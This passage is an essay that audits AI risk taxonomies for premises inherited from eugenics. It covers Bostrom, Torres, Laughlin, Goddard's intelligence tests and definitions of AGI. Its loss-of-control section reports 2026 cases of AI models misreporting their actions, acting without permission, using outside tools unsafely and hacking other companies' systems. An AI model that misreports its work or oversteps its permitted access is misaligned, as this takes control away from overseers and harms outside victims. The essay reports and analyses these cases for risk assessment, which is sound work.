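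The next link is harder to document. About thirty years separate Huxley's essay from the organised transhumanism of the late 1980s, and a shared word and aim don't prove that the two are connected. Krementsov describes how Galton and the Russian physician Vasilii Florinskii both set out to improve humankind without knowing of each other's work, so people can evidently arrive at this idea separately.

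Goertzel is a less important link than he first appears, because Gebru herself remarks that he wasn't very influential in her part of the field. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, matters more. Religion News Service (2026) reports that Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start the company, and has suggested that we will be "the first species ever to design our own descendants". This is good evidence that transhumanist ideas influenced a founder of a leading AI company, but it isn't evidence about the thousands of people who have since joined the industry.

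The most notorious document is a 1996 email by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to define existential risk. He posted it to the Extropians' mailing list when he was a student in London, in a discussion of offensive ways of communicating. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, a report in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, quotes the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites". Bostrom wrote that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He added that most people would take it as an expression of hatred, and he used a racial slur to spell out that hatred.

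Bostrom published *Apology for an Old Email* on 9 January 2023, after he heard that somebody was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material. He wrote that he completely repudiated the email, that he had apologised within 24 hours at the time, and that it did not accurately represent his views "then or now". The claim about his views "then" is hard to reconcile with his having written that he thought the sentence was true. He blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and healthcare for inequalities that sometimes include cognitive capacity. Although he repudiated the email, he left open whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, deferring to people with more relevant knowledge.

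Bostrom wrote that he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but he favoured letting parents choose widely among genetic technologies, including some that enhance a child rather than treat a disease. After an investigation, the University of Oxford concluded in August 2023 that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom has added an extract from that decision to the apology.

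Bostrom's email shows that a founder of the study of existential risk once ranked races by intelligence, as many eugenicists had. It contains no argument about AI, so it can't support or refute a case for AI safety. Vice noted in its report on the email that critics have also objected to Bostrom's concern about "dysgenic pressures", an entry in his 2002 list of existential risks. That entry is more useful for an audit than the email because it is part of a taxonomy.

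Gebru and Torres make a much larger claim when they call discriminatory attitudes widespread in the movement. In the conversation Truthdig published, Torres says that once you start looking for such attitudes, they "sort of pop up everywhere". Their evidence consists of examples. Torres mentions leading longtermists who approvingly cited the work of Charles Murray, known for his writing on race and IQ. Torres also mentions a 1980s book in which the philosopher Peter Singer defended infanticide for some disabled babies.

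That may be true, but anyone who searches decades of any large movement's mailing lists, blogs and books will find ugly remarks. To show that such remarks are unusually common here, somebody would have to run the same search on a comparable group, such as academic philosophers or software engineers in general. The Eugenics Record Office made a similar mistake when it sent field workers to chart the families of people who were already in institutions.

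### Torres on Yudkowsky and Soares

In 2025 Torres directed the argument at *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a halt to the race to build superintelligent AI. Torres's Truthdig article, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, accuses them of hiding what they want. A 2024 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares directs, describes never building smarter-than-human systems as a tragedy, and looks forward to building them "only once we know how to do so safely". Torres argues that the book will leave readers thinking Yudkowsky and Soares never want such systems built.

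Torres's argument depends on the difference between *terminal extinction*, in which our species dies out whether or not anything succeeds it, and *final extinction*, in which it dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants. Torres believes that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction, because they would count digital successors as part of "humanity". Torres calls this "digital eugenics" and considers it more extreme than the old kind because it would replace the species rather than improve it.

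Some of the quotations are damaging. Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wasn't worried about being replaced by a better organism, and added, "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." In another conversation, he said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed life. He also compared having an ordinary child, once enhanced children are possible, to deliberately having a "very crippled child".

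But Torres concludes more from them than they support. Yudkowsky insisted that the world does not face the choice of sacrificing humanity. In the passage about children, he also saw a case for letting living people refuse brain upgrades, which suggests that they mattered to him. And the quotations from conversations are all Yudkowsky's, so they are little evidence of what Soares thinks.

Torres also lists Yudkowsky's failed predictions, including one that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. This is a different kind of argument and in some ways a better one, because a forecaster's record helps us judge how far to trust the next forecast, regardless of where the forecaster's ideas came from.

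The two sides hold similar views of the danger itself. Torres thinks superintelligence is a long way off, but agrees that an uncontrollable one would probably kill everyone on Earth. They disagree about whether anyone could ever control it. Yudkowsky and Soares think it's possible in principle, while Torres doesn't and wants a permanent ban.

### The replies

The best-known replies have appeared in magazines and on blogs rather than in scholarly journals. The fullest is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Torres is a former longtermist, so both writers know the movement well and neither is neutral.

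Brennan concedes that the concept is useful for pointing out assumptions that opponents in Silicon Valley share and outsiders may miss. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it causes deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't special and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Similarly, a medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats arguing would notice how much they agreed on, such as choosing leaders by vote.

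Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a debate as the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist may fear advanced AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. Gebru comes close to granting this in her conversation with Torres, when she says that the "REAL" half of TESCREAL (rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism) doesn't have to be transhumanist. She sees a habit of maximising utility in all seven movements. If that is what they share, it goes back to utilitarianism, which is older than eugenics.

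Brennan also argues that much of what alarms Torres is ordinary moral philosophy. One example is Yudkowsky's question whether it is better to torture one person or to put a speck of dust in the eyes of an unimaginably large number of people. Philosophers routinely invent repugnant cases to test their principles, and hardly anyone acts on them. People who worry about AI also don't usually rely on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, since most of them expect powerful AI within decades. In Brennan's view, the real disagreement is about facts, because whether people worry more about AI or the climate depends on whether they think AI might cause extinction in thirty years.

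This last point goes too far, because two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about how much unborn generations count. Brennan also never discusses the eugenic ancestry, so the essay weakens the case that there is a single movement but does not affect the link through Huxley.

Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, called Gebru and Torres's thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together incompatible philosophies. That seems unfair, because the overlaps are public and the argument doesn't depend on anyone having conspired. The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a stronger criticism, that the thesis is "highly polemical" and ignores many other strands in the history of AI.

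A further objection is that eugenicists also helped create many respectable things. Galton gave statistics the idea of correlation, and scientists in every field use methods that Ronald Fisher devised. Huxley was the first director-general of UNESCO and helped to found the World Wildlife Fund. If a link to Huxley were enough to discredit transhumanism, it would also discredit that charity. Gebru and Torres could fairly answer that wildlife charities don't rank people by intelligence, but that answer depends on what people believe now rather than on the historical link.

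### When the origin of a belief is evidence

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false merely by its origin ("genetic" here refers to genesis, not genes). For example, it would be a fallacy to reject Punnett's equation for the effect of sterilisation because it came from a member of the eugenics society. The algebra is correct, and anybody can rework it. The doctors who opposed the campaign didn't need to attack anyone's motives, because they could test the model against their own patients.

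Knowing where a belief came from can be an excellent reason to give it up, as with Estabrook's report that Carrie Buck's baby was below average. Nobody else had good evidence for that claim, and Estabrook belonged to an organisation that was looking for inherited defect.

Two conditions separate the cases. People must hold the belief only because of the process that produced it, and the process must be unreliable, in the sense that it would have produced much the same belief whether or not the belief was true. Probability theory makes the second condition exact:

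odds after a report = odds before it × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

Suppose one family in five carries some inherited condition, so the odds that a given family carries it are 1 to 4. A field worker labels nine in ten poor families "defective", whether or not they carry the condition. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, so the label leaves the odds at 1 to 4 and is worthless as evidence. An examiner who flags nine in ten of the families with the condition, but only one in ten of the others, produces a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. For a flagged family, the odds rise to 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%.

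A field worker's worthless report that a family has a condition doesn't show that the family is free of it. The question is as open as it was before the visit. Likewise, showing that a claim has bad origins can at most leave open whether the claim is true, and it can't do even that if there is better evidence from elsewhere.

For a risk taxonomy, this reasoning comes down to three questions:

1. Is there a documented link? Shared people, texts, institutions or money count. A resemblance doesn't, as Florinskii and Galton show.
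2. Does the inherited premise still do work? An auditor has to write the premise down and find the step in the present argument that uses it. If no step does, the link is only history.
3. Does the conclusion stand without the premise? The easiest check is to look for people who reject the premise and accept the conclusion anyway, or for evidence that someone gathered without relying on it.

If a conclusion still depends on a premise inherited from eugenics and has no other support, the auditor has grounds to remove it from the taxonomy or mark it as a contested value. The auditor should test each conclusion separately, since some of a movement's beliefs may pass and others fail.

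### Loss of control

Concern about losing control of AI has a documented link to transhumanism through Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who did a great deal to spread it. But the concern is older than their work. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, pioneers of computing and cybernetics, had both raised the possibility by 1960.

The premise most likely to come from eugenics is that intelligence is a single quantity by which minds can be ranked, and that higher minds are entitled or bound to dominate lower ones. Some popular accounts of superintelligence rely on this premise, such as those that compare an AI's superiority over people to people's superiority over cockroaches. But an AI system can escape human control without ranking above people on any such scale, simply by acting against instructions in ways that people fail to notice or stop.

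Developers saw behaviour of this kind in 2026. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article, Zeff (2026) reported the reasons Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave in an interview. Jain said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

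After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July, Anthropic found that its model Claude had done something similar, and Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity evaluation (MacRumors, 2026). OpenAI also paused some of its work on Astra that month because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

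None of this evidence depends on a view about human worth or a hope for posthumans. To check whether a model lied about its actions, a tester needs records of what it did and what it told the user. Gebru and Torres might reply that AI companies advertise the danger of their products to make them sound powerful. That suspicion is reasonable in general, but it fits this case poorly, because OpenAI gave up a launch and admitted that its newer model was less honest than the one before. The Hugging Face breach also had a victim outside the company.

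Torres rejects every part of the TESCREAL outlook and still expects an uncontrollable superintelligence to kill everyone. This is the best evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on the inherited premise, so loss of control belongs in a taxonomy of AI risks regardless of what Huxley believed.

The 2026 incidents establish that developers can't yet fully control the systems they have, but some advocates of AI safety would like to establish more. The claim that a later system could cause extinction needs a further argument about much more capable machines. Putting this danger before all others because it threatens trillions of future lives also requires a value judgment that no test of a model can supply. A historical link to eugenics may help explain why researchers and donors took up this danger early, even though the danger is real.

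### A posthuman future

The link to eugenics counts more against the goal of a posthuman future. That link runs through Huxley, who held both ideas and saw no conflict between them. The goal inherits the premise that some kinds of people or minds are better than others, and that we ought to bring the better ones into existence. Yudkowsky openly relies on this premise in his remark about children, which treats an ordinary human child as a defective version of something else.

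Some forms of the goal don't need that premise. Bostrom's case for parental choice can rest on the freedom of parents, and a person who wants to live to 200 needn't think less of anyone who doesn't. Both positions face serious objections. One is that many private choices could together put the same pressure on disabled people that eugenicists once applied by law. Torres also argues that a liberal eugenics would be illiberal in practice. But a defender can answer these objections without ranking human beings.

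The freedom to change oneself gives nobody a right to replace people who would rather stay as they are. The case for replacing humanity therefore rests on the judgment that its successors would be better. There is no equivalent of the Astra tests for that judgment, because experiments can show whether a model deceives its users but not whether a universe full of digital minds would be worth more than one with people in it.

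The judgment could still be correct, and some philosophers would defend it by arguing that happiness is equally good in any kind of mind. They would have to make that case openly to people who stand to lose by it. But the judgment can easily enter a taxonomy without anyone arguing for it, if the compilers list "human extinction" as a risk and leave "human" undefined. They should state whether a future with thriving digital successors and no living people would count as that catastrophe.

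## Checking the definitions: what counts as harm, potential and intelligence

The word "human" in "human extinction" looks like plain biology, but two people who read it differently will draw up different lists of catastrophes. Most definitions in a risk taxonomy contain words like this. An auditor can look for them in four steps:

1. Underline every word that expresses approval or disapproval, and every word that nobody could apply without choosing a standard, such as "serious", "normal" or "desirable".
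2. Find out who decides when the word applies.
3. Substitute a rival reading that an informed person could hold.
4. Go through the list again under the rival reading, and note which entries enter or leave.

A loaded-sounding word is harmless if redefining it would not move any entries in the taxonomy. But if redefining it would move half of them, the compilers have settled part of the taxonomy by their choice of definition, and they should explain that choice to readers.

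### Laughlin's useful citizen

Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office defined his terms with great care. According to Wellerstein's *Harry Laughlin's "Model Eugenical Sterilization Law"*, Laughlin thought most states made little use of their sterilisation laws because the laws were badly drafted. Courts had struck some down, and others were too confusing to apply. The 1922 text of his model law therefore starts with ten definitions.

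Laughlin defined a socially inadequate person as one who "fails chronically in comparison with normal persons" to be "a useful member of the organized social life of the state". The key words are "normal" and "useful". The definition applies "regardless of etiology or prognosis", meaning whatever the cause of the failure or the chance of recovery. It exempts the young, the old, and people with curable injuries or passing illnesses, but only if their own families look after them adequately. The test of usefulness therefore depends partly on what a person's family can afford, since an old man supported by his daughter would lose his exemption if he entered a poorhouse.

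The phrase about etiology also applies to Laughlin's list of ten "socially inadequate classes". An obvious alternative definition would drop the phrase and require an inherited cause, as one would expect of a law about heredity.

| Laughlin's class | People he explicitly included | If the cause must be inherited |
|---|---|---|
| Feeble-minded | | Some stay |
| Insane | The "psychopathic" | Some stay |
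| Criminalistic | The delinquent and wayward | Leaves |
| Epileptic | | Some stay |
| Inebriate | Habitual drug users | Mostly leaves |
| Diseased | People with tuberculosis, syphilis, leprosy and other chronic infections | Leaves |
| Blind | People with seriously impaired sight | Some stay |
| Deaf | People with seriously impaired hearing | Some stay |
| Deformed | The crippled | Some stay |
| Dependent | Orphans, "ne'er-do-wells", the homeless, tramps and paupers | Leaves |

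Being an orphan isn't hereditary, so heredity can't be what the ten classes share. Their members seem instead to be people Laughlin expected to cost the public money or cause it trouble. The list also doesn't follow from the definition of inadequacy that precedes it. Laughlin himself had epilepsy, as Wellerstein points out, so he belonged to the fourth class. Yet he helped to run a research office and advised a congressional committee, which made him useful by any ordinary standard.

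The law did not allow sterilisation for membership of a class alone. It applied to a "potential parent of socially inadequate offspring", somebody likely to pass on "inferior or degenerate" qualities. But Laughlin gave no biological description of these qualities. A quality counted if it would make the person who showed it socially inadequate in the state's normal environment, so the test again depended on usefulness. An investigator could find a pauper, a drunkard and an orphan in one family, draw them on a pedigree, and offer it as evidence of an inherited defect. Laughlin had set aside the causes of their troubles in his first definition, and heredity then became the explanation. He also stretched "heredity" to cover infections and poisons that pass from parent to child before birth, so a baby born with syphilis counted as a hereditary case.

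The threshold was low as well. A person met it if at least half of his or her possible children would carry a gene for such a quality, even if none of them showed it. In Punnett's single-gene model, a healthy carrier passes the gene to half of his or her children on average. Every carrier therefore meets the test. With *q* again as the proportion of defective gene copies, the model gives:

proportion of carriers = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

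When one person in 100 has the condition (*q* = 0.1), carriers make up 18% of the population, so Laughlin's definition would have covered eighteen healthy carriers for each affected person.

Each decision would look scientific. A State Eugenicist trained in heredity and pedigrees would give an opinion, and a court would then settle what the law calls a "question of fact", with a jury of six if either side asked for one. Jurors could reject the pedigree, but they would not decide whether a pauper is a defective person, because the legislature would already have decided that by adopting the definitions.

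Critics saw the problem at the time, and Allen (2011) collects their objections in *Eugenics and Modern Biology*. K. L. Kenrick, a British writer, argued in 1914 that conditions such as feeble-mindedness were too vague and subjective to mean anything. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan wrote in 1925 that it was extravagant to claim a single gene for feeble-mindedness before anyone had said where the condition begins and ends. David Heron, himself a committed eugenicist, attacked the American research in 1913. Its investigators searched family histories for ancestors they could call feeble-minded and often read the trait into whatever descriptions they had, which a tighter definition would have made much harder.

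### Bostrom's "potential"

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Car theft is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and existential risks are global and terminal. He defined existential risks as those that could wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

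"Potential" is the main word to underline, because deciding what would curtail it requires a view of what humanity ought to become. Bostrom makes his view explicit in his four classes, three of which refer to posthumans, the radically enhanced successors that transhumanists hope for.

| Class | What happens | Entries | Premise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Eleven, including nuclear war, engineered viruses, asteroids and badly programmed superintelligence | Killing everyone is bad |
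| Crunches | People survive but can never become posthuman | Resource depletion, a static world order, "dysgenic" pressures, technological arrest, something unforeseen | Never becoming posthuman is a catastrophe |
| Shrieks | Posthumans exist, but realise only a sliver of what is possible and desirable | Takeover by a mind copied into a computer, flawed superintelligence, a repressive global regime, something unforeseen | A view of which posthuman futures are desirable |
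| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what we value | Evolution that erodes our values, destruction by aliens, something unforeseen | A view of what is valuable, except for destruction by aliens |

An auditor who counted only outcomes that kill everyone would keep the eleven bangs and destruction by aliens, though nuclear war would qualify only if it left no survivors. The auditor would remove the other eleven entries, so almost half the list depends on the word "potential".

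A taxonomy could restore some of those entries for other reasons. A permanent global tyranny, for example, is terrible for the people who live under it, whatever anyone thinks about posthumans. There is no such separate reason to list technological arrest. If people live well for a very long time without becoming posthuman, calling their history a catastrophe depends entirely on a judgment about what they should have become.

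"Intelligent life" needs underlining as well. A superintelligence that exterminated humanity would itself be intelligent and have originated on Earth, so on a literal reading, Earth-originating intelligent life would survive. Bostrom clearly considered this a disaster, because he listed it among the bangs. But his wording doesn't specify whether the loss is the people or the future they might have led to, so a compiler who means the people should write "people".

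Bostrom acknowledged much of this. He wrote that we can't tell which scenarios are shrieks unless we know what is desirable, and he tried substituting a different definition of "desirable" himself. If a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive, then a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because almost everyone alive today would die before it came. He left that question unresolved.

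### The "dysgenic" entry

Critics often cite the third crunch but seldom report all of it. Bostrom put "dysgenic" in quotation marks. He wrote that an advanced society may depend on a large enough share of intellectually talented people, and that in some places people with greater intellectual achievements seemed to have fewer children. Over a long period, he wrote, humanity might then evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species".

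He immediately gave reasons to discount this. IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, although it wasn't settled whether real ability had risen much. Parents would soon be able to choose genes associated with intellectual capacity, health and long life. And human evolution was too slow to have a significant effect before other developments made the issue moot.

Bostrom gave no probability for dysgenic pressures. He thought a crunch of any kind was much less likely than a bang, and advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking. However, he also said he had tried to list the entries in each class in rough order of probability, and he put dysgenic pressures ahead of technological arrest, which is odd given that he expected them never to matter.

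Bostrom therefore did not predict a dysgenic decline, but an auditor can still object to the entry. Nobody dies in the scenario, so it qualifies only under the "potential" part of the definition. It also adopts the eugenic premise that civilisation is in danger when less accomplished people have more children. Bostrom cited no study for this fertility pattern, and the Eugenics Record Office had failed to find it in its own files. He did not propose to stop anyone from having children, which is an important difference from Laughlin, and the remedy he mentioned was parental choice. But the entry still treats a group of people having children as a hazard.

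*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) lists the four classes in Bostrom's new classification of 2013: extinction before technological maturity, failure to reach maturity, reaching it in an irredeemably flawed way, and ruin afterwards. Technological maturity means roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. The second class is divided into collapse without recovery, repeated collapse, and a plateau. Dysgenic pressures no longer have their own heading, but a slow decline in ability that left technology on a plateau would still fit, because the definition keeps the premise on which they were originally included.

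### Who decides what humanity's potential is

*Democratising Risk* criticises the field from inside. When Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp first posted it in December 2021, Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Kemp was at a similar centre in Cambridge. They call the field's dominant school the "techno-utopian approach" and describe it as combining transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise total well-being in the universe) and strong longtermism (the view that, in some situations, effects on the distant future are decisive).

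Cremer and Kemp imagine humanity living sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's definition, this is an existential catastrophe, in the same category as near-term extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect few people would agree, and want researchers to ask the public.

Their evidence about public opinion is weaker. They report that under a quarter of philosophers in one survey favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and that 90% of the 760 respondents to a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association were men. The first figure doesn't measure how many people care about the far future, and the second describes who joined an association. Cremer and Kemp also accept that an unrepresentative view may be correct, but they object to a small group settling such a question for everybody.

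Cremer and Kemp's argument about vagueness is stronger. The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risk more neutrally, as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, and leaves people to decide what that potential is during a later period of collective thought, which he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that we have to know what our potential is before we can say what threatens it. They prefer Bostrom's openness in one respect, because readers can see his transhumanist values and reject them. They also point out that journalists have reported Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as an estimate for extinction, which is much narrower.

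Cremer and Kemp want to separate the scientific study of extinction and global catastrophe from the ethics of extinction and the question of what makes a good society. This would let a researcher estimate the chance that an engineered virus kills everyone without first deciding whether people ought to colonise space. They don't claim that it would remove all values from risk analysis.

Defenders of the broad definition reply that it can serve many ethical views. Anyone who believes that the future could hold much more value than the present, and that we ought to protect that future, has a reason to use the definition. The value might be happiness, knowledge, justice or the survival of a tradition. They add that a small community does no harm by specialising in a problem that most people neglect.

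This reply works for extinction, which ends every one of those goods. It works less well for the rest of the list, because people with different values will interpret "potential" differently. An egalitarian might remove technological arrest and add a society in which an enhanced caste rules everyone else. Bostrom has written that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology may itself be an existential catastrophe, so a ban on enhancement could go on his list. The egalitarian could accept the same definition and want that ban as a safeguard. A taxonomy that uses the broad definition should therefore state how its compilers interpreted "potential".

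Cremer and Kemp also claim that the techno-utopian approach discourages its followers from halting dangerous technology, because giving up on technological progress would count as a catastrophe. That may describe some of the literature, but it doesn't necessarily follow from the definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, hopes for posthuman successors and still campaigns to stop the race to superintelligence.

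### Intelligence at Ellis Island

Words such as "superintelligence" and "AGI" bring the term "intelligence" into AI risk taxonomies, and psychologists were already disputing that term a century ago. In 1913 the staff of Henry Goddard, research director of a New Jersey institution for the "feeble-minded", spent two and a half months giving intelligence tests to immigrants at Ellis Island, mostly through interpreters. The Survey's *Two Immigrants Out Of Five Feebleminded* (1917) summarised the results for general readers.

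Goddard's staff chose their sample by judgement, not at random. Government doctors first removed everyone they recognised as mentally defective, and the testers then passed over people who were obviously intelligent. From those who remained, the testers picked people who seemed representative of four groups: 35 Jews, 22 Hungarians, 50 Italians and 45 Russians. They left eight children out of the analysis, reducing the total from 152 to 144. The psychologist Palij (2007) quotes Goddard's statement that the study made "no attempt to determine the percentage of feeble-minded among immigrants in general". But Goddard largely withdrew this caveat by adding that a correction for the missing people would be small.

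On the usual scale, Goddard's tests classed 83% of the Jewish immigrants tested as feeble-minded, 80% of the Hungarians, 79% of the Italians and 87% of the Russians. Allen, in *Flaws in Eugenics Research*, repeats these figures without explaining how the testers chose their subjects, so the figures look like estimates for whole populations. Goddard's critics should report his method as carefully as they would expect him to.

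Even Goddard found the figures hard to accept. He made a second scale from the questions that three-quarters of the immigrants had passed, and a little over 40% of the Jewish immigrants still failed it. Changing the questions alone had halved the proportion of people classed as "feeble-minded". One question he dropped had required them to define common objects by something better than their use, and 60% had given answers like "something to eat on" for a table.

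Goddard thought the second scale too lenient because its standard seemed "too low for prospective American citizens". How well someone must define a table to become an American is a political question, and nobody can answer it with an intelligence test. Deportations for feeble-mindedness rose by about 350% in 1913 and 570% in 1914, compared with the previous five years, and The Survey attributes the rise partly to the experiment. Two years after the tests, Goddard's institution looked for fifty of the immigrants. It found two and heard about three more, and all five were apparently doing well. Five people are too few to settle anything, but they were the only ones for whom anybody had compared the label with how they lived.

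### Lippmann and the Army tests

Psychologists tested about 1.7 million American soldiers during the First World War and afterwards announced that the average American adult had a mental age of about fourteen. The racial theorist Lothrop Stoddard took this figure as a fact about American minds. The journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the tests in six articles directed at the claim that psychologists could measure everyone's inborn intelligence. In *The Mental Age Of Americans*, Lippmann (1922) answered that the average adult cannot be less intelligent than the average adult, any more than the average mile can be three-quarters of a mile long.

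The joke is good but slightly unfair, because an average recruit could get the same score as an average fourteen-year-old without contradiction. The mistake is to conclude that adults fall short of a proper adult level, when the only evidence for that level is how adults perform.

Lippmann's more lasting objection was about what the tests measured. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, he contrasted them with a ruler. People can measure length in soldiers or in bricks because they have learned to isolate it, but nobody had isolated intelligence. In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, he compared the testers to a committee that claims to establish every man's lifelong athletic capacity with a test lasting under an hour. He wrote that a test might be excellent for sorting schoolchildren into classes without being a reliable measure of intelligence. In *The Future For The Tests*, he complained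 that the testers made claims about heredity although their own observations of children began at the age of four.

Lewis Terman, the Stanford psychologist whose revision of an earlier French test was the basis for much of this work, replied sarcastically in *The Great Conspiracy*. He compared Lippmann to William Jennings Bryan, the politician who campaigned against the theory of evolution. History Matters, a website for teachers of American history, summarises Terman as arguing that people plainly differ in intellectual endowment and that psychology could now measure the differences. Lippmann could have granted that people differ, because it doesn't follow that one number captures the differences or that they are inborn.

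In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring treated intelligence as whatever the tests measure. This answers Lippmann's comparison with the ruler, because Boring doesn't claim that the tests measure anything else. But we can then infer very little about a person from a low score. Boring mentioned competent Army surgeons who had scored poorly and whose value to the Army nobody questioned. They had low intelligence by his definition but were useful members of society by Laughlin's. Anyone who wants to judge a person's worth from a score has to establish the connection separately.

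### Borrowed definitions of AGI

The first version of *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 study of the language model GPT-4 by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, took its definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 researchers had signed in 1994. The definition is mild, describing a general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. But the statement also includes claims about average differences in IQ between racial groups. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote it during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, Charles Murray and Richard Herrnstein's book on IQ and class. After critics pointed this out, Bubeck and colleagues removed the citation. Later versions use an informal definition based on reasoning, planning and learning from experience.

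This provides a natural test of the procedure. The source changed, but the abilities stayed almost the same and the case for GPT-4 was no weaker, so the borrowed sentence had brought no racial premise into the results. There was still a good reason to remove the citation, since citing a document as an authority on intelligence lends credibility to everything else in it.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) borrows much more. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which psychologists built by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together in people. It takes ten broad abilities from the model, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a weight of 10%. Raymond Cattell, whose name comes first in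 the model, wrote in favour of eugenics in the 1930s, so this definition also has a documented historical link to eugenics.

The definition does not depend on its link to Cattell's eugenics. Testing whether a program can remember a list implies nothing about which people should have children, and a researcher who detests Cattell's politics would give the program the same score. Abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines, but that is a scientific worry about the test's validity and has little to do with values.

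The choices that Hendrycks and colleagues added are more open to dispute. "Well-educated" makes schooling part of the standard, and a definition based on a competent nurse or farmer would require other abilities, including physical ones. The equal weights also affect the score. A system with perfect scores on nine abilities and zero for storing new long-term memories gets 90%, but it would get 70% if that ability counted for 30% of the total. The statistics behind the psychological model can't determine which weighting is right, because that depends on what we want the score for.

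The 2025 definition of AGI may be useful to someone who wants to know how broadly AI can replace educated workers, but it is a poor criterion for a class of risks. The AI agents that breached Hugging Face in 2026 needed hacking skill and a tendency to exceed their instructions, and neither depends on an overall score. If a taxonomy reserves "loss of control" for AGI, it leaves out a dangerous system with a bad memory. Compilers can avoid this by defining the class by what a system does and whether people can stop it, not by general intelligence.

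## Checking the categories: which harms are listed, merged or left out

Even with clear definitions, somebody has to decide which class each case belongs in, and that decision can turn an impression into a statistic. Davenport's *The trait book* (1912), a 52-page handbook for this purpose, gave human traits code numbers for the Eugenics Record Office's field workers to record.

Numbers suit some traits well. The office asked the public for family histories of haemophilia, albinism and red hair, and two visitors to the same house would probably agree about who had red hair. Traits of character are harder to put into numbers, because field workers often learned of them at second hand. The office's manual, *The Study of Human Heredity* by Davenport, Laughlin and colleagues (1911), tells the worker to start with a patient in an institution and ask about friends and relatives. She then visits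 the home, "armed with recent personal knowledge of the patient", and interviews the relatives, friends and family physician.

Suppose the invented code 500 means "shiftless". A neighbour says one man can't keep a job, a sister calls another man a dreamer, and a doctor mentions a third drinks. The worker writes 500 for each man, and a clerk copies it onto three index cards. A researcher can then count three shiftless men, compare their families with others and draw them on a pedigree, without knowing that the informants described three different things. If one of the men lost his job because a mill closed, the cards will show that only if there is a code for mill closures.

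Detail could be lost even when the field workers were capable. Isabelle Kendig started as a field worker in 1912 and later became chief psychologist at St. Elizabeths Hospital in Washington, according to Harris's *Eugenics, Social Reform, and Psychology* (2021). The filing system made the loss easy to overlook. The American Philosophical Society's *Eugenics Record Office Records*, a guide to the surviving archive, lists the trait cards and the field workers' files as separate series, so a user could look up a trait without opening the notes behind it.

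A code is trustworthy if two coders would give the same case the same number, and if a reader can trace the number back to the original observation. An auditor can check an AI taxonomy for both properties.

### Building a taxonomy from other taxonomies

The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is a database of risks taken from earlier lists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built the database. Their searches found 17,288 records, and they assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43 that proposed a classification of AI risks. Experts and readers later recommended 122 more, of which 31 qualified. The team excluded documents that were not in English and those that dealt with only one sector, place or kind of risk.

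Slattery and colleagues copied each risk in its original wording and sorted it under two schemes. The causal scheme uses a version of Roman Yampolskiy's questions about cause, intent and timing. The domain scheme sorts risks by kind of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

When Slattery and colleagues published the repository in August 2024, it listed 777 risks from 43 documents. It now lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that nine documents added in April 2025 contributed about 600 risks, more than three-quarters as many as the original 43 documents. A few documents with long lists can therefore change the totals a great deal.

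| Domain | Documents that mention it | Share of all risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | 26% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 77% | 19% |
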